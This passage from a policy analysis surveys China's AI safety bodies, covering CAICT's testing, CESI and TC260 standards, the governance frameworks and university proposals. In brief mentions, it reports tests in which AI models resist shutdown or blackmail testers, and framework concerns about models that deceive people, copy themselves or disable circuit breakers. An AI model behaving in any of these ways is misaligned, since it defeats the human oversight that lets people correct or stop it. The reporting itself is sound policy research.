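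Another part of the framework applies to the whole industry. CAICT wants companies to share information about weaknesses and is building a database where security companies and independent researchers can report AI vulnerabilities. It has updated its benchmark to cover five areas: content, protection, applications, particular settings and frontier risks. CAICT admits that the industry still has no agreed way to test safety, so different organisations' results are hard to compare.

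Most of this is sensible and would be familiar to a corporate security department. CAICT thanks Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and a state bank, among others, for their help, which may explain why so much of the advice is practical. The report is less developed on loss of control. It discusses models that resist shutdown or blackmail their testers, but relies on experiments by others, such as Palisade Research and Anthropic. CAICT's own figures are about hallucination, and the report gives no results from the benchmark's new frontier section.

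Two months earlier, CAICT had explained its priorities in its November 2025 safety report, which ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It rated loss of control over highly capable AI a "medium-low priority" because it considered this very severe but unlikely in the near term, though it still recommended monitoring and technical preparation. The report did not discuss chemical, biological or nuclear risks. AI Safety in China found this surprising because Yu Xiaohui had publicly stressed their importance. CAICT leads MIIT's institutes on AI safety, but catastrophic risks are a fairly small part of its work.

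### CAICT in China's safety network

CnAISDA grew out of Chinese experts' contact with foreign safety institutes. Britain and the United States announced theirs at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, and some Chinese experts began to want one too. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that after the Party leadership called for an AI safety supervision system in July 2024, several groups in Beijing and Shanghai seemed to compete for the role of national institute.

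China eventually brought existing organisations together in CnAISDA instead of choosing one. CnAISDA launched in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI summit. Its founding members were Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Lab, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, CAICT and CCID. Its Chinese name contains the word for "network", which describes it better than "association". The Chinese name also puts development before safety, the reverse of the English order.

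In mid-2025 CnAISDA apparently had no budget or staff of its own and did not test models itself. Its main job was to represent China in discussions abroad. Tsinghua was central to the network and provided its address and telephone number. The government's role was less clear, though an NDRC official had publicly confirmed that the government backed it, and the head of an NDRC centre spoke at its Shanghai meeting that July.

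CAICT is one of the members with practical work to contribute. It already had a testing programme and relationships with the main AI companies, and it led the work on the network's commitments. Wei Kai of CAICT is also listed among CnAISDA's leaders.

Singer and colleagues call CCID the most surprising participant and offer two possible reasons for including it. CCID might provide administrative support, as it does for industry associations, or it might represent industrial development alongside members who care more about safety. CCID helped present the 2025 commitments, but this doesn't show which explanation is right.

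### Competing testers and industrial promotion

CAICT is not the only state body working on AI testing. On 18 May 2026, CNCERT announced an initiative on AI cybersecurity testing under the guidance of the CAC and other agencies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team announced initiative on AI cybersecurity* (2026). At about the same time, CAICT was preparing its own summer tests, many of which also cover cybersecurity, such as whether attackers can take over an agent or use a model to write malicious code. CNCERT works for the internet regulator and CAICT for the industry ministry, so a company may have reasons to deal with both. Digital Policy Alert lists CNCERT's initiative as still under deliberation, so it's too early to tell how much the two will duplicate each other's work.

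The overlap is clearer for guardrails. A research institute under the Ministry of Public Security also tests them, against that ministry's own specification. A company announcement, 中华网's *权威认可！启明星辰集团AI安全网关获大模型安全防护围栏产品（增强级）认证* (2026), announces a certificate that the institute gave to the security company Venustech in the same month that Shumei publicised its grade from CAICT. Both products are supposed to stop attacks such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the material a model reads. A buyer can't easily compare the two certificates because the testers used different standards. The China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, another state body, offers a qualification for companies that provide AI security services, under a guide it issued in June 2026.

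CAICT also helps MIIT promote the industry, which makes it more like CCID. In November 2025 the ministry invited companies, universities and research institutes to compete for AI innovation tasks covering the foundations of the AI industry, AI in manufacturing, intelligent products and shared technical support. Under MIIT's notice (2025), applicants had to register by 20 November on a website that CAICT hosts. Provincial authorities and large state-owned companies then confirmed their recommendations on the same site. Most provinces could recommend up to 50 projects, while six that offered extra support could each recommend 20 more.

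MIIT leads the selection, so hosting the website does not let CAICT choose the winners. But it does give CAICT a central role in a programme whose participants can receive local funding and help finding customers. Shortlisted participants have up to two years to finish their work, after which MIIT will commission an outside institution to test the results. MIIT has not named the institution in its notice, but both CAICT and CCID's testing centre do this kind of work.

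## CESI, TC260 and the universities: standards and proposals for rules

CESI and TC260 mainly produce standards, which take longer to make than CAICT's certificates and pledges because each standard has to go through drafting, public comment and approval.

### How an AI standard is made

A national standard starts with a request. CESI collected 187 requests in January 2025, on subjects from terminology to safety, according to its *National AI Standardization Work Report* (2025). A technical committee chooses which requests to develop, and the Standardization Administration of China (SAC) approves each project and gives it a number. A letter in the number shows the type of document: Q for a mandatory standard, T for a recommended one and Z for technical guidance.

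The committee then forms a drafting group from institutes, companies and universities, sometimes through an open call. It publishes the group's draft for comment, and its members review the revised version before the SAC gives final approval.

Guidance can change a lot on its way to becoming a national standard. In February 2024 TC260 published technical guidance on generative AI services, with tests for bias, privacy violations, copyright infringement and forbidden political content. It also encouraged companies to pay attention to "long-term risks", such as models that deceive people, copy themselves or help someone make biological weapons. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* notes that the guidance included no tests for these risks. The first draft of the national standard based on it, published for comment that May, dropped the passage on long-term risks. The finished standard, GB/T 45654-2025,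 followed a year later.

The missing tests may explain the cut, since a standard is most useful when an inspector can check each requirement. Whatever the reason, a reference to extreme risks in an early Chinese document is poor evidence that companies will ever have to act on them.

Each committee's secretariat handles proposals, meetings, drafts and comments. It can't approve a national standard, but it can affect which proposals move quickly and who hears about them. TC260's secretariat also organises and publishes practice guides in its own name, so it has more freedom with these than with national standards.

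### Who runs the committees

Three committees handle most of the AI standards work described here. TC28/SC42, the AI subcommittee of the national information technology committee, dates from March 2020 and covers AI in general. TC260 covers cybersecurity, and MIIT/TC1 writes standards for the AI industry.

| Committee | Safety and governance work | Role of MIIT's institutes |
|---|---|---|
| TC28/SC42 | Trustworthiness, risk management | CESI appears to run the secretariat |
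| TC260 | Security of generative AI, labelling of AI content | CESI appears to run the secretariat |
| MIIT/TC1 | Risk prevention, ethics, data and information security | CAICT as host of the secretariat, CESI as a vice-chair |

The evidence is clearest for MIIT/TC1, because MIIT's founding plan for the committee places the secretariat at CAICT and requires CAICT to provide working conditions and funding. CESI's role in the other two secretariats is less certain. CESI presents TC28/SC42's projects alongside its own work and gathers proposals for national AI standards. It is also listed first among the organisations that drafted a recent guide from TC260's secretariat. All of this is what one would expect from a host institute, but it doesn't formally confirm that CESI hosts either secretariat.

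Even without that confirmation, CESI does a lot of work for TC260. CESI belongs to MIIT, the industry ministry, while TC260 works under the guidance of the CAC, the internet regulator. The CAC therefore relies on MIIT's experts to write some of its technical documents, which makes it hard to treat the two authorities as rivals with separate staffs.

The committees' responsibilities overlap too. All three can write standards on managing AI risks, and both TC28/SC42 and MIIT/TC1 work on agents. In a policy on AI in manufacturing, MIIT and seven other departments told these committees, and others for data and chips, to cooperate more closely on standards for safety, governance and ethics. SESEC dates the policy to January 2025, but the ministry's web page for it is from 2026. The instruction suggests officials saw some risk of duplication.

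### CESI's standards and tests

Most of CESI's AI standards are about making products work and work together. This matches the government's plan, MIIT's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), issued jointly with the CAC, the NDRC and the SAC. The plan set a target of more than 50 new national and industry standards by 2026. Safety and governance make up one of its seven parts. The others cover supporting hardware and data, key technologies, products, manufacturing, uses in other industries, and basics such as terminology.

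CESI also tests models, and has built a benchmark called LMBench with separate parts for general ability, particular industries and security. By July 2025 it had tested language models from ten organisations, including Alibaba, Baidu, Zhipu and China Mobile, and used the results to create a "whitelist" for state-owned enterprises. It was also helping Sinopec, State Grid and China Southern Power Grid choose models.

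A place on that list could be worth more to a model developer than a safety certificate, because state-owned companies are such large customers. The list also gives CESI a lot of influence for an institute with no power to regulate. CESI helps write the standards, tests products against them and advises the buyers, so, like CCID, it has a conflict of interest.

The security part of LMBench checks for legal compliance, alignment with approved values and privacy protection. CESI's slides don't list any tests for dangerous capabilities or loss of control. CESI says the global focus has moved from safety regulation to innovation and development.

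CESI also has some influence abroad. Its experts serve as convenor and secretary of a working group in the international AI standards committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. China led nine of the committee's 81 standards in mid-2025, one more than the United States but far fewer than the European Union's 31.

### TC260's safety framework

TC260 has a much broader view of safety in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which it has updated every September since 2024. Under the CAC's guidance, CNCERT organised the drafting of version 2.0, which was released on 15 September 2025.

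TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 sorts nearly 30 risks into three groups. Inherent risks come from the technology itself, such as biased training data or models that nobody can explain. Application risks come from its use, including deepfakes and failures in critical infrastructure. Derivative risks, which had not been a separate category before, are wider effects such as job losses, energy use and harm to education, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

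Version 2.0 also introduced principles for grading risks, based on three questions:

- How intelligent is the system?
- What are people using it for?
- How widely are they using it?

The answers lead to one of five levels: low, moderate, considerable, major or extremely serious. By this logic, a film recommendation tool should rank far below an agent that helps run a power grid. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) find the system rather general and bureaucratic, but TC260 meant it as a starting point for each sector's regulators to adapt.

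To prevent loss of human control, the drafters wanted people to keep the final say at critical stages of an AI system. For extreme situations they proposed "circuit breakers" and "one-click control". These precautions are sensible but only work if the system can't disable or avoid them. To make it harder for terrorists to get help with weapons, developers should keep sensitive nuclear, biological, chemical and missile data out of training.

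The advice on open-source models is weaker. The drafters recognised that criminals could use these models to train malicious ones and that flaws could spread to every product built on them. Their main technical answer, which Sheehan and Singer call unsatisfying, was to assess the spread of flaws more thoroughly. That does little to stop a criminal who has already downloaded the model.

Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important changes in version 2.0. Sheehan and Singer agree that it is significant but expect control over political content to remain the main driver of binding rules.

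TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026 at the opening of cybersecurity week in Jinan. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) attributes it to "the Chinese government", which makes a technical committee's non-binding document sound more official than it is.

The biggest change is the attention to agents. In the preface, TC260 says AI is moving from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and warns that attackers can now automate attacks on a larger scale. It also sees early signs of AI improving itself, and asks whether the speed and direction of progress could go beyond what people can predict or control. A new appendix on managing the risks of agents is about nine pages long in Chinese, three times as long as the appendix on grading.

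In an interview, 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained that this is because what an agent does online can now directly affect the physical world. Wen also said that regulators could measure companies against the framework, so a company that ignores it may have more to explain during an inspection.

### From framework to standard

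WG9, TC260's new AI safety/security working group, leads many of the standards that follow from version 2.0's list of risks, according to Sheehan. Previously, a TC260 group on emerging technology covered AI along with quantum computing, blockchain and cloud computing.

Agents are an example of how a risk can move from the framework towards a binding requirement. Their rapid development was one reason for updating the framework in 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. In July 2026 the SAC approved a project for a mandatory standard on basic safety/security requirements for agent applications, a subject within WG9's field. The industry weekly *网信产业动态周报* called it the first of its kind in the world. The SAC has only approved the project, so companies don't yet have a standard to follow.

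But standards projects sometimes come before the framework. In July 2025, two months before version 2.0, CESI listed a proposed standard on security for agents that use the mobile internet. The mandatory project came two months before TC260 published its long appendix on agents in version 3.0.

The grading system has a similar history. Ten days after releasing version 2.0 of the framework, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for classifying and grading AI applications, a proposal already on CESI's July list. The same community of experts works on both frameworks and standards, so the framework probably explains standards already in preparation as well as prompting new ones.

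CESI's list also shows where standards work had made less progress. It contains 21 national standards or proposals on safety and governance, 14 of which have the "Cybersecurity Technology" label that TC260 uses. They deal with subjects such as training data, guardrails, robots, children's use of AI and the detection of AI-generated content. None has a title about loss of control, self-replication or weapons. The list is older than version 2.0, though, and a general standard on risk management could cover some of these dangers.

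### Counting the drafters

Standards usually name the organisations that helped to write them, which offers a rough way to compare the institutes. For example, TC260's draft guide *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), on the security of AI applications, names 22 organisations, with CESI first. The guide is less authoritative than a national standard, but its list of drafters shows whom the secretariat turns to.

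| Type of organisation | Number named |
|---|---|
| CESI | 1 |
| Other MIIT institutes | 2 |
| CAC-linked and national security or testing centres | 4 |
| Centres for broadcasting, transport, health, education and emergencies | 5 |
| State banks | 2 |
| Research laboratories | 2 |
| Technology companies | 6 |
| CAICT, CCID and universities | 0 |

The centres for health, transport and other sectors fit TC260's plan for regulators to adapt the grading system to their own fields. The companies are Volcano Engine, Kuaishou, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Xiaomi and Ant Group. Several of them would have to apply the guide to their own products.

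The zeros are uncertain because the list ends with "etc.", so other organisations may have taken part. Contributors also vary by document. CAICT and several universities helped with CESI's 2021 white paper on AI standards, though CCID wasn't listed there either. CESI's named partners on four standards for robots and other "embodied" AI include one university, Beihang, but not CAICT or CCID. The acknowledgements in version 2.0 of the safety framework include universities, leading laboratories and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei.

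CESI therefore appears in every list in this small sample, while CCID doesn't appear by name in any. The lists show that CESI does much of the organising, but they aren't enough to rank the other bodies.

A list also cannot show who influenced the text. A company might win a single clause that saves it millions, while an institute listed above it spends months correcting definitions. Some organisations may join mainly to learn what is coming or to advertise their involvement. Comparing successive drafts with the comments each organisation submitted would give much better evidence of influence.

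### What the universities contribute

University scholars can talk to foreigners and discuss possible laws without committing a ministry to anything. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, founded in 2020, makes good use of this freedom. Xue Lan leads it, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, is its honorary president. Both have often spoken about severe risks from AI.

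The institute holds an annual international forum, which in 2023 included a session on frontier AI safety with participants from Anthropic. In February 2026 the institute posted the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum's *Outcome Report* (2026) on the previous year's meeting. Some of the institute's leading figures also work with another Tsinghua centre that runs an unofficial dialogue with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. Participants in the dialogue have discussed AI in weapons and nuclear command, written a shared glossary and suggested topics for official talks between the two governments.

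Tsinghua scientists are also prominent in the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In April 2026 Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin met Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others at the Royal Society in London. In a joint statement, they warned that groups with limited technical skills could master some state-level cyberattack methods within a year, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). They called on countries to work together against AI-enabled cyberattacks and the misuse of biology.

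Legal scholars focus on domestic law. A group of law professors proposed an AI law that would require safety assessments for "critical AI", and CAICT's industry alliance held discussions of the draft in 2024. Other scholars suggest how to apply existing laws. Zhang Linghan argues in *构建多方协同治理格局 合力共筑网络安全屏障* that the AI provision in the revised Cybersecurity Law should guide officials to both support research and manage risks. The provision calls for better ethics rules, risk monitoring and new methods of oversight, but leaves these terms largely open to interpretation.

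Fudan University published two reports for the World AI Conference in July 2026 that go further than most work from the ministry institutes. The more practical one, *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, by Yao (2026) and a team of Fudan researchers, calls for governments to agree on red lines for intolerable risks, including highly autonomous systems that escape control and AI attacks on power grids or financial systems. It proposes more flexible regulation for less sensitive uses and would let countries differ on matters such as privacy and jobs.

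Yao and colleagues also note that in many military systems nominally under human control, the person in charge has little real chance to intervene and simply approves the machine's recommendations. The same could happen in civilian systems that follow TC260's principle of leaving the final decision to people. A test of human control would have to check whether the person had enough time, information and authority to refuse.

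The other Fudan report, *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (2026) by Yang Qingfeng and colleagues, argues that sorting AI risks into levels works for ordinary AI but will fail for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Grading a risk requires estimating how likely it is and how much harm it would do. But a person who becomes attached to a chatbot may gradually change how they think and what they want, so the danger grows out of the relationship and is hard to calculate in advance.

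Their solution is a kind of ethical contract between people and machines. Software would monitor the relationship for ethical conflicts, suspend disputed actions and leave people to settle them. They call a system that builds such contracts an "ethicist AI". The idea is speculative, and it isn't obvious why a superintelligent system would keep to the contract. Their criticism of grading is more useful, because TC260's five levels also depend on judging a system before anyone knows all its effects. Fan Kefeng of CESI, a standards institute, was one of the report's advisers, so the argument has reached at least one person there.

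### Do officials listen?

When version 2.0 of the framework came out, Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, wrote that academics were still arguing intensely about AI governance but seemed to have limited influence on policy. It added that the government had become more cautious, and that the CAC was using TC260's annual updates to maintain its influence instead of rushing out new binding rules.

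Some evidence suggests that experts' proposals do influence Chinese AI policy. Expert committees under the Ministry of Science and Technology wrote principles for AI ethics and governance. Sheehan finds that some of these still influence the language of major documents, including China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. Leading experts' push for an AI safety institute also led to CnAISDA.

In both cases the experts influenced what the government talked about more than what companies had to do. Scholars such as Hong Yanqing and Wen Yuheng also explain official documents to the public, but that doesn't show that they changed the text.

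A national AI law would provide a better test. Once the government releases its draft, anyone can check whether it includes the professors' safety assessments for "critical AI".
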